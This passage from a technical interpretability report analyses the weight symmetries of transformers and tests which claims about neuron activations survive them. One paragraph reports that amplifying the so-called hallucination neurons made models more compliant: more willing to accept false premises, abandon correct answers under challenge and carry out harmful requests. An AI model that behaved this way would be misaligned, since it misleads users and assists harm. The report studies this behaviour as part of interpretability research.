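The gate itself can't be rescaled this way, because the argument about GELU also applies to SiLU, with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of Φ(z). But the linear branch never passes through σ, so c may be negative. If the gate is 0.5 and the linear branch is 4, the activation is 2. Reversing the signs of Uᵢ and Vᵢ changes the activation to −2 but leaves the layer's output unchanged, so even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. Sweeney proves that these sign flips preserve the output and notes that any other nonzero rescaling does too.

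We cannot add a constant to the activation of any of these neurons. For ReLU and GELU, adding a nonzero constant t would require σ(cz + d) = mσ(z) + t. If c is positive, both σ terms tend to 0 as z becomes very negative, so t must be 0. If c is negative, the left side grows without limit while the right side tends to t, so the equation cannot hold. A ReLU activation is therefore on a ratio scale and a GELU activation on an absolute scale. A gated activation has a real zero, but neither its unit nor its direction is fixed, so it fits none of the five types of scale described earlier. Units also belong to individual neurons, so we can double the activations of neuron 17 and leave those of neuron 18 alone, which is like measuring one rod in inches and the next in centimetres.

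With other nonlinearities, the activation may change differently from the input. If σ squares its input, tripling the input multiplies the activation by nine. If σ is a bell curve, reversing the input's sign leaves the activation unchanged. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Godfrey and colleagues find only reordering, but their definition allows only linear changes, so their list is complete only for changes of that kind. Reversing the sign of the sigmoid's input turns an activation a into 1 − a, which is not a linear change, and we can undo it by reversing the sign of Vᵢ and adding the old Vᵢ to the layer's output bias.

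In a network without skip connections, each hidden layer can have its own A, because the next layer's input weights can undo the change to its output. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with ReLU neurons. They transformed one layer's inputs, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. A random reordering with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation, which no change in the next layer's weights can undo on all inputs.

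The group relates different versions of one network, but separately trained networks need not be related by it. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another, with only a reordering and rescaling in between, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, though a general linear map did clearly better. They also argue that the ReLU group gives a reason to look at individual neurons, because the only finite sets of directions that the whole group maps onto themselves lie along the neurons' axes. In a ResNet-50, an image network, single coordinates were more often interpretable than random mixtures of them, but this advantage disappeared in a version without a nonlinearity at the point they examined.

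### Attention heads

An attention head compares a query vector, which it computes at the position it is updating, with a key vector from each position it can read. If the matrices W_Q and W_K compute queries and keys from the residual stream, the score between positions i and j is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

We can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by its inverse transpose, Λ⁻ᵀ:

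(ΛW_Q)ᵀ (Λ⁻ᵀW_K) = W_Qᵀ Λᵀ Λ⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K.

Take a query (3, 1) and a key (2, 4), whose dot product is 10. If Λ multiplies the query's first coordinate by 10 and the key's first coordinate is divided by 10, the vectors become (30, 1) and (0.2, 4), and their dot product is still 6 + 4 = 10. The query is now more than nine times as long, and the angle between query and key has grown from 45 to 85 degrees. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derived the allowed transformations by writing a general transformation for every weight matrix and solving for the ones that cancel.

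The head then uses its scores to form a weighted sum of value vectors W_V xⱼ, and an output matrix W_O maps the sum into the residual stream. A weighted sum is linear, so an invertible matrix M passes straight through it:

(W_O M⁻¹) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (M W_V xⱼ) = W_O Σⱼ pᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates in which a model's numbers are easier to store at low precision, uses the case where M is a rotation. It notes that the same step doesn't carry over to neurons. We can rotate the neuron activations and rotate the output weights back, but we can't absorb the first rotation fully into the weights, because the nonlinearity comes before it.

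Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The heads in a group must therefore share one M and one Λ. In every version of attention, we may also reorder the heads, as long as we keep each head's matrices together and don't split up any group.

These transformations leave two products of weight matrices unchanged, W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, so neither product depends on the head's own coordinates. The first determines which positions the head attends to, and the second determines what it writes when it reads from a given position. Their entries do depend on the residual stream's coordinates, so reordering those coordinates reorders the products' rows and columns, but rotating the residual stream preserves the eigenvalues of both products.

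Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which reduces the set of admissible transformations of queries and keys. The model divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, or planes, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes xᵢᵀW_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K xⱼ, where the rotation R(Δ) depends on the distance Δ between the two positions. Λ is now admissible only if it cancels out of this score at every distance, and most matrices don't.

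To find those that do, write the two coordinates in a plane as one complex number, q for the query and k for the key. Their contribution to the score is the real part of q̄ e^{iθ} k, where the bar denotes the complex conjugate and θ grows with the distance. For any nonzero complex number w, replace k by wk and q by q/w̄. Then

(q̄/w) e^{iθ} (wk) = q̄ e^{iθ} k.

Multiplying by a complex number rotates the plane and stretches it equally in all directions, so each plane has one free angle and one free positive scale. Planes that rotate at different speeds can't mix. The resulting group, given in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), consists of one nonzero complex number per plane for each head's queries and keys, any invertible matrix for each head's values and outputs, and reorderings of the heads. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), Wang and Wang have characterised the whole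 symmetry group of standard transformers, including the rotary case, and found that these symmetries preserve outputs to machine precision.

In a head with 128 dimensions, Λ has 16,384 free parameters without rotary encoding and 128 with it. *GaugeQuant* does not use the rotations that remain for queries and keys, because they have too few parameters to help. The remaining freedom still matters for interpretation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that we can stretch one plane without stretching the others, which changes both the lengths of keys and the angles between them.

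Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2, or 1.3% of its total, and about four fifths of them come from attention heads. His figure of 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is too high because he gives every head a free Λ, which LLaMA's rotary encoding does not allow.

The two invariant products also contain usable information about what heads do. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) computes, without running the models, how much W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K varies with distance, relative to its size without rotation. This measure was low for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its rank correlation with a score for induction behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. Bento concedes that one admissible change still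 affects the measure, the shift of attention scores derived below.

### The residual stream

In the residual stream, a change of coordinates has to be the same at every depth. Each layer adds its output to the vector that arrives through the skip connection, and we can't add two vectors written in different coordinates. Suppose, then, that we replace every residual vector x with Gx, where G is orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that GᵀG = I. The weights fall into two groups. Matrices that read from the residual stream (those for queries, keys and values and the input weights of the neurons) become WGᵀ, and matrices that write to it become GW:

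reading: (WGᵀ)(Gx) = Wx
writing: (GW)v = G(Wv)

The queries, keys, values and neuron activations are unchanged. So far any orthogonal G works, and only the normalisation layers can rule some out.

No rotation alters the size by which RMSNorm divides x. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain γⱼ. To work in the new coordinates, the layer needs new gains γ′ such that rescaling after G has the same effect as rescaling before it. In matrix form, diag(γ′) G = G diag(γ), and for each entry of G this means

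γ′ᵢ Gᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ γⱼ.

Wherever Gᵢⱼ is not zero, γ′ᵢ must equal γⱼ. A new coordinate can therefore combine two old ones only if their gains are equal. If all gains differ, every row of G has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because G preserves length, so G is a signed permutation. The gains follow the same permutation but keep their signs, because G already applies any sign changes to the vector.

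LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so we can no longer flip their signs one by one. For example, (3, 1, 2) has average 2 and becomes (1, −1, 0). If we flip the first coordinate of the input, we get (−3, 1, 2), which has average 0 and so stays the same instead of becoming (−1, −1, 0). We can still flip all three coordinates together, because the average changes sign too. We then only have to flip the signs of the constants that LayerNorm adds at the end.

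Sweeney's theorem combines these results for standard transformers. A model with RMSNorm admits every signed permutation, while a model with LayerNorm admits only those that reorder the coordinates and either keep every sign or flip them all. If the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates and are not folded into the neighbouring weights, RMSNorm admits no other orthogonal transformations.

Equal gains in a single layer don't matter, because G has to satisfy the condition at every normalisation layer. Sweeney compared the stored gains of five models. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had exactly the same gain. But no two coordinates in any of the five models had the same gain as each other in every layer.

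The theorem's last condition is easy to remove. If a matrix W is applied to the normalised vector, we can replace W with W diag(γ) and set all the gains to 1 without changing the output. Equal gains don't distinguish any axes, so every orthogonal G is admissible in a model with RMSNorm. Sweeney notes that two compression methods, SliceGPT and QuaRot, rotate models in this way. With LayerNorm, we can also move the gains and constants into the next layer, but G must preserve the average, which means keeping the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. Van Nierop uses this group of rotations.

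Sweeney's theorem thus addresses a narrower question than our test does. A transformer whose gains all equal 1 is still a transformer of the same form, so if we hold only the function and the form of the layers fixed, we can absorb the gains and rotate. To rule out rotations, we must also keep the gains as stored, apart from their order. This condition is reasonable when a claim is about a particular residual coordinate, because after a general rotation no single coordinate corresponds to the original one. However, a claim that is invariant under signed permutations but not under rotations depends on the stored gains as well as on the function.

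Models that use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to compute the final scores for the next token are an exception. Absorbing the last normalisation layer's gains would change one copy of this matrix and not the other, which the form of the model doesn't allow. If these gains are all different, only signed permutations are admissible, even under our less demanding condition.

Sweeney checked the theorem by applying random admissible transformations to seven models and recording the largest change in any logit, the score from which a language model computes the probability of a token. The vision model received five random images, and the other six models each received five short prompts.

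| Model | Normalisation | Change applied | Largest change in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000074 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000128 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000086 |
| T5-small | a version of RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000076 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | reordering | 0.000023 |
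| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | reordering | 0.000004 |
| GPT-2 (control) | LayerNorm | independent sign flips | 105.8 |

Exact arithmetic would give zero in the first seven rows, so the nonzero values there are rounding error. In a second control, Sweeney added output biases to TinyLlama and left them untransformed, which changed a logit by 10.1. These tests show that the permitted changes preserve the model's outputs up to rounding error, while two particular mistakes alter them. Only the proof shows that no other orthogonal changes are permitted when the gains are kept separate.

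The freedom to rotate is also useful in training, because the results of optimisers such as Adam depend on the choice of axes. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) computes training updates in a rotated coordinate system and reports training 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with the standard optimiser AdamW, in models with up to 8 billion active parameters.

### Two shifts outside the theorem

Sweeney considers only transformations that multiply the residual vector by a matrix. In a model with LayerNorm we can also add the same number c to every residual coordinate, because LayerNorm subtracts it again:

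(x + c𝟏) − average(x + c𝟏) = x − average(x),

where 𝟏 is the vector (1, 1, …, 1). The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (103, 101, 102) both become (1, −1, 0). In a model such as GPT-2, LayerNorm stands before every layer that reads the residual stream, including the final one, so nothing downstream can detect the shift. To produce it, we can add a constant to every entry of an output bias. We can also add the same row to every row of an output matrix, and c then varies from token to token. So while only differences between residual coordinates matter in GPT-2, the sign of a single coordinate is arbitrary. RMSNorm allows no such shift, because it doesn't subtract the average.

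Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, allows a similar shift:

e^{sⱼ+c} / Σₖ e^{sₖ+c} = e^c e^{sⱼ} / (e^c Σₖ e^{sₖ}) = e^{sⱼ} / Σₖ e^{sₖ}.

In an attention head, c can differ between queries. If we add a vector b to all the keys, the score q · kⱼ becomes q · kⱼ + q · b, and the added term is the same for every key. In a model without rotary encoding, we can therefore set the key bias to anything without effect. With rotary encoding, the added term depends on the distance between the query and the key, so the bias matters. Bento's measure is sensitive to such shifts, although Bento expects the usual penalty on large weights during training to keep the shifts small in practice.

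The final logits can be shifted in the same way. If we add one vector to every row of the matrix that computes them, all logits for a given text move by the same amount. Logits of 5 and 3 for two words might become 105 and 103, and the first word would still be e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second. If the function we hold fixed gives probabilities, differences between logits are meaningful, but the value of a single logit is not. If that function gives the logits themselves, this shift is not admissible. A model that uses one matrix for both input and output has fewer admissible transformations, because the shift would also change the vectors that enter the network.

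### A borderline case: rescaling each depth separately

Normalisation layers also remove the overall size of the residual vector. If we multiply the token vectors and everything the layers add to the residual stream by the same positive number, the stream is scaled by that number at every depth and the model still computes the same function. (This is exact only if we also adjust the small constant that prevents division by zero.) Sweeney's theorem doesn't cover this rescaling because it is limited to changes that preserve length.

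*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) lets the factor vary with depth. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a residual vector contributes to the model's final output. For each depth ℓ, the lens uses a matrix Jₗ, the average rate at which the final residual vector changes with the one at depth ℓ. Mazaheri states that for any positive numbers aₗ there is a network that computes the same function with aₗhₗ in place of the residual vector hₗ. This change multiplies Jₗ by a ratio of two of these factors, so Mazaheri draws no conclusions from the size of Jₗ. The lens's final readout doesn't change, because the last normalisation layer removes the ratio.

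Whether such a network is still a transformer of the same form depends on the skip connection. In the original network, a layer F turns hₗ into

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + F(norm(hₗ)).

Write h′ₗ = aₗhₗ for the rescaled vectors and multiply both sides by aₗ₊₁. Since norm(h′ₗ) = norm(hₗ), we get

h′ₗ₊₁ = (aₗ₊₁/aₗ) h′ₗ + aₗ₊₁ F(norm(h′ₗ)).

The output weights of F can absorb the factor in the second term. The factor in the first term is the skip connection's multiplier, which is exactly 1 in an ordinary transformer. So if the form we hold fixed includes the skip connection, aₗ must be the same at every depth, but if we hold only the function fixed, we can choose aₗ freely at each depth.

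Van Nierop found the same obstacle for rotations. If we put an adjustable matrix into every skip connection, each layer can have its own rotation, and he regards the ordinary skip connection as one choice of coordinates among many. But the skip connection is the same in every trained model and no one fits it to data, so this report treats it as part of the form of a layer, which it resembles more than it does a unit of measurement. "The residual vector is three times as long at layer 20 as at layer 10" is then meaningful when every layer is rescaled by the same factor, although it depends on the skip connection's factor of 1, which the designers could have chosen differently.

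### Which transformations apply where

Before using these results, we have to specify where in the network we read a number. Yao and colleagues stress that a single change of weights can have different effects at different places. Multiplying a head's queries by Λ can distort their lengths and angles without changing any residual vector. Similarly, a signed permutation of the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's activation, and the residual coordinates stay the same when the neurons are reordered. They add that we may require a claim about a model's function to hold under more transformations than the architecture allows, but not fewer.

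| Where we read the number | Admissible transformations | Compensating change |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | reordering; multiplying each neuron by its own positive number | divide the neuron's output weights by that number |
| GELU neurons | reordering | reorder the output weights |
| Gated neurons (SwiGLU) | reordering; multiplying each neuron by its own nonzero number, even a negative one | divide the neuron's output weights by that number |
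| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix on the queries | inverse transpose on the keys |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | one rotation and one positive rescaling per plane | same rotation and inverse rescaling on the keys |
| Values | any invertible matrix | inverse matrix in the output weights |
| Attention scores | adding one number to all scores of a query | none, softmax removes it |
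| Final logits, if only probabilities count | adding one number to all logits of a prediction | none, softmax removes it |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains as stored | reordering; one sign flip for all coordinates; one positive rescaling for all depths; adding one number to all coordinates | matching changes in all weights that read or write; LayerNorm removes the added number |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains as stored and distinct | reordering; a separate sign flip for each coordinate; one positive rescaling for all depths | matching changes in all weights that read or write |
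| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains absorbed | any rotation or reflection; one positive rescaling for all depths | matching changes in all weights that read or write |

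## Checking claims about individual neurons

Once we know a layer's admissible transformations, we can check a claim about its neurons with algebra. We write the claim as a formula in the activations, replace every activation with its transformed version, and see whether the formula can change from true to false or from false to true.

Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i on input x. The transformations can reorder neurons, in which case the index in the claim changes to follow its neuron. They also multiply aᵢ(x) by a factor cᵢ, which can differ between neurons. This factor can be any positive number for ReLU neurons and any nonzero number for gated neurons, but it is always 1 for GELU neurons.

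"Neuron 17 is twice as active on the French text f as on the German text g" becomes

a₁₇(f) = 2a₁₇(g), and after rescaling c₁₇a₁₇(f) = 2c₁₇a₁₇(g).

Dividing by c₁₇ gives back the original, so the claim passes in all three kinds of layer. "Neuron 17 is more active on f than neuron 18 is" means a₁₇(f) > a₁₈(f). If the two activations are 3 and 2, this is true, but we can double neuron 18's activations and get 3 > 4, which is false. So the claim fails in ReLU and gated layers.

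One numerical counterexample is enough to show that a claim fails the test, but showing that it passes requires an argument that covers every admissible transformation. Trying many random transformations isn't enough, because they can all miss a counterexample. If the activations of neurons 17 and 18 are 3 and 0.001, rescaling each by a factor between 0.1 and 10 never reverses their order, but multiplying only neuron 18's activation by 10,000 does.

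The verdicts below apply to forms of claim. A form passes if, whatever the activations, no admissible transformation changes the truth value of a claim of that form. Even if a form fails, some claims of that form may keep their truth value under every admissible transformation. For example, if neuron 18's activation on f is zero and neuron 17's is positive, no positive rescaling can make neuron 18's activation larger than neuron 17's.

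A yes-or-no claim can also be invariant when the number it is based on is not, so Karasan defines invariance separately for a statistic and for the decision we get by comparing it with a threshold. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a positive factor can change its activation, but not whether that activation is above 0. It can change whether the activation is above 0.1, because multiplying 0.2 by 0.4 gives 0.08.

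### Values and signs

"Neuron 17's activation on this text is 2.3" fails the invariance test for a ReLU neuron because, like "Stendhal weighed 150", it gives no unit. "Neuron 17's activation on this text is half of its largest activation on this dataset" passes, since rescaling the neuron multiplies both activations by the same factor.

For a GELU neuron, the original claim passes the invariance test, because only the order of the neurons can vary without affecting what the network computes. But an activation of 2.3 can have a larger effect in one GELU neuron than in another, because a neuron with a longer output vector Vᵢ adds more to the residual stream. A comparison of two GELU activations can therefore be meaningful and still be a bad guide to which neuron matters more.

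It is meaningful to ask whether the activation is above zero for ReLU and GELU neurons, but not for gated neurons, because the sign of their activation is a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) therefore ignore the sign of the similarity between gate and output weights when they classify neurons by the angles between their weight vectors in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

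Some claims about individual neurons remain meaningful, as a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B shows. In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations into four groups by the signs of the gate's input and the linear branch. This neuron's output vector points towards the word "again", and both sets of input weights point away from it. From the weights, they expected the two signs to agree most of the time, which would make the activation positive. Instead, the gate's input was positive and the linear branch negative on 67.7% of tokens, so the activation was negative.

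The claim "this neuron is mostly negative" fails the invariance test, because flipping the signs of the neuron's linear input weights and output weights would make those negative activations positive. The flip doesn't change aᵢVᵢ, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the claim "on at least 67.7% of tokens this neuron pushes away from 'again'" passes, provided we take the direction of "again" relative to other words (for reasons covered with logits below).

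The most interpretable group was the 17.3% of tokens on which both inputs were negative. SiLU turns a negative gate input into a slightly negative number, never below about −0.28, so its product with the negative linear branch is positive. The largest activations in this group tended to occur where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed them, because the strongest occur when both inputs are positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in that group.

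Reversing the neuron's sign swaps the names of the groups in pairs, but each group keeps the same texts. The gate's sign also stays the same, because the gate cannot be rescaled. So "above zero on every French sentence" is a meaningful criterion for a gated neuron if it applies to the gate, but not if it applies to the activation.

### One neuron on several inputs

A standard way to find out what a neuron responds to is to list the texts on which its activation is highest. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a positive number keeps their order, so the list passes the invariance test for ReLU and GELU neurons. For a gated neuron, the factor can also be negative, which makes the highest activations the lowest. For gated neurons, we should either show the texts with the highest and lowest activations, without treating either set as the "real" one, or rank texts by the absolute value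 of the activation.

Gated neurons don't fit Stevens's classification. On his scales, a claim that survives every order-preserving change also survives multiplication by a constant, because he allows only positive constants. Gated neurons also allow negative ones. If a gated neuron's activations on two texts are 2 and 1, reversing the sign gives −2 and −1. Their ratio is still 2, but the text that had the higher activation now has the lower one. So "twice as active on French" passes the invariance test if taken as a claim about the ratio, while "more active on French" fails, even though it seems to be the weaker claim.

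### Several neurons on one input

A list of the most active neurons on a text fails the invariance test. In a ReLU layer, multiplying the activations of any ten active neurons by a large enough number, and dividing their outgoing weights by the same number, makes them the top ten without changing the function the network computes. In a gated layer, this works for any ten neurons with nonzero activations, because the multiplier can also be negative.

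To compare neurons we need a quantity from which their separate units cancel. One such quantity is the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream,

|aᵢ| · ‖Vᵢ‖ = |cᵢaᵢ| · ‖Vᵢ/cᵢ‖.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a measure of this type to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. They divided the length of each neuron's contribution by the length of the whole layer's output, recorded this ratio while a model answered trivia questions, and trained a linear classifier on the ratios to separate true from false answers. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights drove most of them to zero, leaving fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Mistral-7B, the classifier using these neurons classified 78.4% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons.

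Dividing by the layer's output also removes the overall scale of the residual stream, so the claim "neuron 17 contributes 2% of the layer's output" passes the invariance test in the models they studied. If they had trained the classifier on raw activations, the penalty would have favoured neurons with large activations, which need only small weights, and the selection would have depended on the units of measurement.

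In a model with LayerNorm, however, the length of Vᵢ isn't fixed, because we can add the same number to all its entries without changing its effect on the rest of the network. For example, adding 10 to both entries of (1, −1) gives (11, 9), which increases the length from 1.4 to 14.2. Subtracting the average of each Vᵢ's entries from every entry before measuring its length removes this ambiguity. The models in the hallucination study all use RMSNorm, so they don't need this step.

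We could also divide each activation by the neuron's own maximum or standard deviation over a dataset. The result passes the invariance test too, but it only measures the activation relative to the neuron's other activations. A neuron may be at its maximum and still contribute almost nothing to the layer's output.

### Averaging over neurons

Suppose we want to know which of two inputs excites a layer more, and we average the activations of its neurons. Narens and Luce used two people rating two objects to show what can go wrong, and their example carries over to two ReLU neurons:

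| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2 |

Input a has the higher mean. Now multiply the activations of neuron 1 by 10 and those of neuron 2 by 2, and divide their output vectors by the same numbers:

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 13 | 16 |

Input b now has the higher mean, although the network still computes the same function. The mean adds numbers in different units, so the neuron with the larger numbers dominates the result. If both neurons had to be rescaled by the same factor, the order could not change.

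Rescaling the neurons by positive factors cannot change the order if every neuron is at least as active on a as on b, and at least one is more active. Each term of the sum is then at least as large on a as on b, whatever the factors. If even one neuron is more active on b, we can make its factor large enough to reverse the order. For a ReLU layer, "more active on average" is therefore meaningful only in the first case, where the separate activations already tell us more than the average does.

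The geometric mean multiplies the activations and takes a root. For input a it is √(2 × 3) ≈ 2.45, and for input b √(3 × 1) ≈ 1.73. After rescaling, the values are √120 ≈ 10.95 and √60 ≈ 7.75. In general

(c₁a₁ · c₂a₂)^{1/2} = (c₁c₂)^{1/2} (a₁a₂)^{1/2},

and since the factor (c₁c₂)^{1/2} is the same for both inputs, it cannot reverse their order. Unfortunately, a single neuron at zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. ReLU neurons are often at zero, and in a layer with thousands of them nearly every input would tie with every other. Leaving out the zeros doesn't help, because two inputs would then usually have different sets of neurons and the factors would no longer cancel.

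Dividing each activation by the neuron's average over a dataset works better. If the dataset consists only of a and b, the two neurons' averages are 2.5 and 2, so their relative activations are 0.8 and 1.5 on a (mean 1.15) and 1.2 and 0.5 on b (mean 0.85). This comparison passes the invariance test, but the claim has to name the dataset because the result depends on it. If we add a third input on which neuron 1 is at 0 and neuron 2 is at 20, the order reverses, with means of 0.79 for a and 0.96 for b.

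Weighting each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector needs no dataset. If V₁ has length 1 and V₂ has length 4, input a scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 and input b scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. After the rescaling, the lengths are 0.1 and 2, and the scores are still 14 and 7.

We can still use the mean in some claims. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965), in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, say that whether a statistic is appropriate depends on the statement we make about it. We can compare one ReLU neuron's mean over many French texts with its mean over German texts, because rescaling the neuron multiplies both means by the same positive factor.

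### How sparse a layer is

Researchers call a layer sparse if only a few of its neurons respond to any given input, and they measure this in several ways.

The share of neurons with activations above zero passes the invariance test for ReLU, since cᵢaᵢ is above zero exactly when aᵢ is. It also passes for GELU, but there it doesn't separate active neurons from inactive ones, because GELU is slightly negative for negative inputs and only approaches zero. In a gated layer, the share of positive activations fails. The share of nonzero activations passes but is close to 100% on every input, so the share of positive gates is a better substitute. Thresholds such as "larger than 0.1 in absolute value" fail in both ReLU and gated layers.

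The L1 size of a layer's activations is the sum of their absolute values. In the two-neuron example, it is 5 for a and 4 for b before rescaling, but 26 for a and 32 for b afterwards. Rescaling reverses which input has the smaller L1 size, so the claim that one input gives a sparser pattern because its L1 size is smaller fails for the same reason as the comparison of means. Dividing the L1 size by the Euclidean length of the activation vector removes a factor common to all neurons but not their separate factors. For comparing inputs, the corresponding measure that passes the invariance test is the sum of |aᵢ| · ‖Vᵢ‖.

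Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. When we compute it for one neuron over many inputs, rescaling the neuron by a factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c⁴. The kurtosis stays the same, even if c is negative, so it passes the invariance test in every kind of layer. Kurtosis over many neurons on one input fails the test in ReLU and gated layers, because rescaling the neurons by different factors can change it. For example, four ReLU neurons with activations 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a kurtosis of 1. Dividing the third activation by 3 and multiplying the fourth by 3 gives 1, 1, 1 and 9, which have a kurtosis of 2.33.

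Researchers use kurtosis over residual coordinates as evidence that a model's own axes are special. In a model with RMSNorm, this kurtosis needs to be computed from deviations around zero instead of around the mean. We can reverse the sign of any single coordinate and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output, but the reversal changes the mean of the coordinates and so every deviation from it. Kurtosis computed around zero stays the same under any signed permutation of the coordinates.

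### Interventions on a neuron

Claims about what a neuron does often rest on changing its activation and observing the output. Such a claim passes the invariance test only if the intervention, carried out as described, has the same effect on the transformed network as on the original.

Setting neuron i to zero removes aᵢVᵢ from the layer's output. In the rescaled network it removes cᵢaᵢ · Vᵢ/cᵢ, which is the same vector. If the model uses LayerNorm and we have added a constant to the entries of Vᵢ, the removed vectors differ only by a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), and the next LayerNorm cancels the difference. So "deleting neuron 17 makes the model answer in English" passes the invariance test for ReLU, GELU and gated neurons, because the allowed changes to their activations leave zero unchanged. This isn't true of a sigmoid neuron, because we can replace its activation a with 1 − a, and setting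 the new activation to zero is the same as setting the old one to 1.

Multiplying an activation by a fixed number passes the invariance test by the same argument. Replacing the activation with the neuron's activation on another text, or with its average over a dataset, also passes, because rescaling the neuron changes the replacement and the original activation by the same factor.

The claim "Adding 5 to neuron 17 makes the model answer in French" fails the invariance test if neuron 17 is a ReLU neuron. Adding 5 to the neuron adds 5Vᵢ to the layer's output in the original network but 5Vᵢ/cᵢ in the rescaled one, which is 0.5Vᵢ when cᵢ = 10. If the model needs at least 2Vᵢ to switch languages, the claim is true of the original network but false of the rescaled one. For a gated neuron, cᵢ can also be negative, and the addition then pushes the output in the opposite direction. The claim passes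 the test for a GELU neuron.

We can repair the claim by measuring the dose in standard deviations of the neuron's activations over a dataset. Sweeney did this with residual coordinates, using doses of 2, 4 and 8 standard deviations. A standard deviation has no direction, so for a gated neuron we also have to specify which way to push, for instance "in the direction the neuron takes on this French text".

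Gao and colleagues used only interventions that pass the invariance test. They multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning more willing to accept false premises in a question, follow misleading context, give up a correct answer when challenged and carry out harmful requests. Some models, however, became less compliant at intermediate factors.

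*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used the same kind of intervention to test the related claim that these neurons control the rate of hallucination itself, using three models and 200 questions in each of several subject areas. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of hallucination in the area they came from by 0.0019, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The claim that deleting these neurons reduces hallucination is therefore meaningful, but it appears to be false in these models. This doesn't contradict the finding about compliance, which is a different behaviour.

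### Ranking units by importance

Ranking units by the effect of deleting them also survives rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* compared this ranking with the ranking by raw gradients, which rescaling can rearrange arbitrarily. In 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, rescaling never changed which three heads had the largest effect when deleted, but the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. Rescaling also changed the gradient rankings of gated neurons. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the lists of neurons with the largest gradients before and after rescaling had a median overlap of only 35%.

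These differences can matter a lot in practice. In one case the author took two sets of weights for a film-review classifier that made identical predictions, and removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients from each. Four of the 22 heads removed differed between the two sets, and the resulting accuracies were 50.9% and 94.8%. Rescaling each pair of weight matrices to equal size before computing gradients made the two lists of heads identical, but removing the heads on that list could still damage the model.

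Deleting thousands of neurons one at a time takes a lot of compute. A faster method is to multiply a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The negative of this product is a first-order estimate of how the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. Multiplying the activation by a constant c, including a negative one, divides the gradient by c, so the product stays the same and passes the invariance test. The estimate can be poor when the loss curves strongly between the present activation and zero, but it still does not depend on the activation's units.

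Deleting an attention head is less safe than the 66 tests suggest, because they covered only rescaling. In a model with biases, each head's value vectors contain a constant part. Because the attention weights add up to 1, this part adds the same vector to the head's output at every position, so we can move it into the layer's output bias. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, does this by default and includes a note that it doesn't matter which head such a bias belongs to.

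Moving the constant part of an attention head's output into the output bias changes the effect of deleting the head. Suppose the constant part contributes (5, 0) to the residual stream. Before the move, deleting the head removes (5, 0) along with everything that depends on the text. After the move, (5, 0) remains in the output bias. Replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset has the same effect in both versions. Neurons don't have this problem, because we cannot add a constant to their activations and compensate elsewhere.

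### Setting a residual coordinate to zero

Residual coordinates in a model with LayerNorm do have an arbitrary zero, so the vectors (3, 1, 2) and (103, 101, 102) are interchangeable. Set the first coordinate of each to zero:

| | Original vector | Shifted vector |
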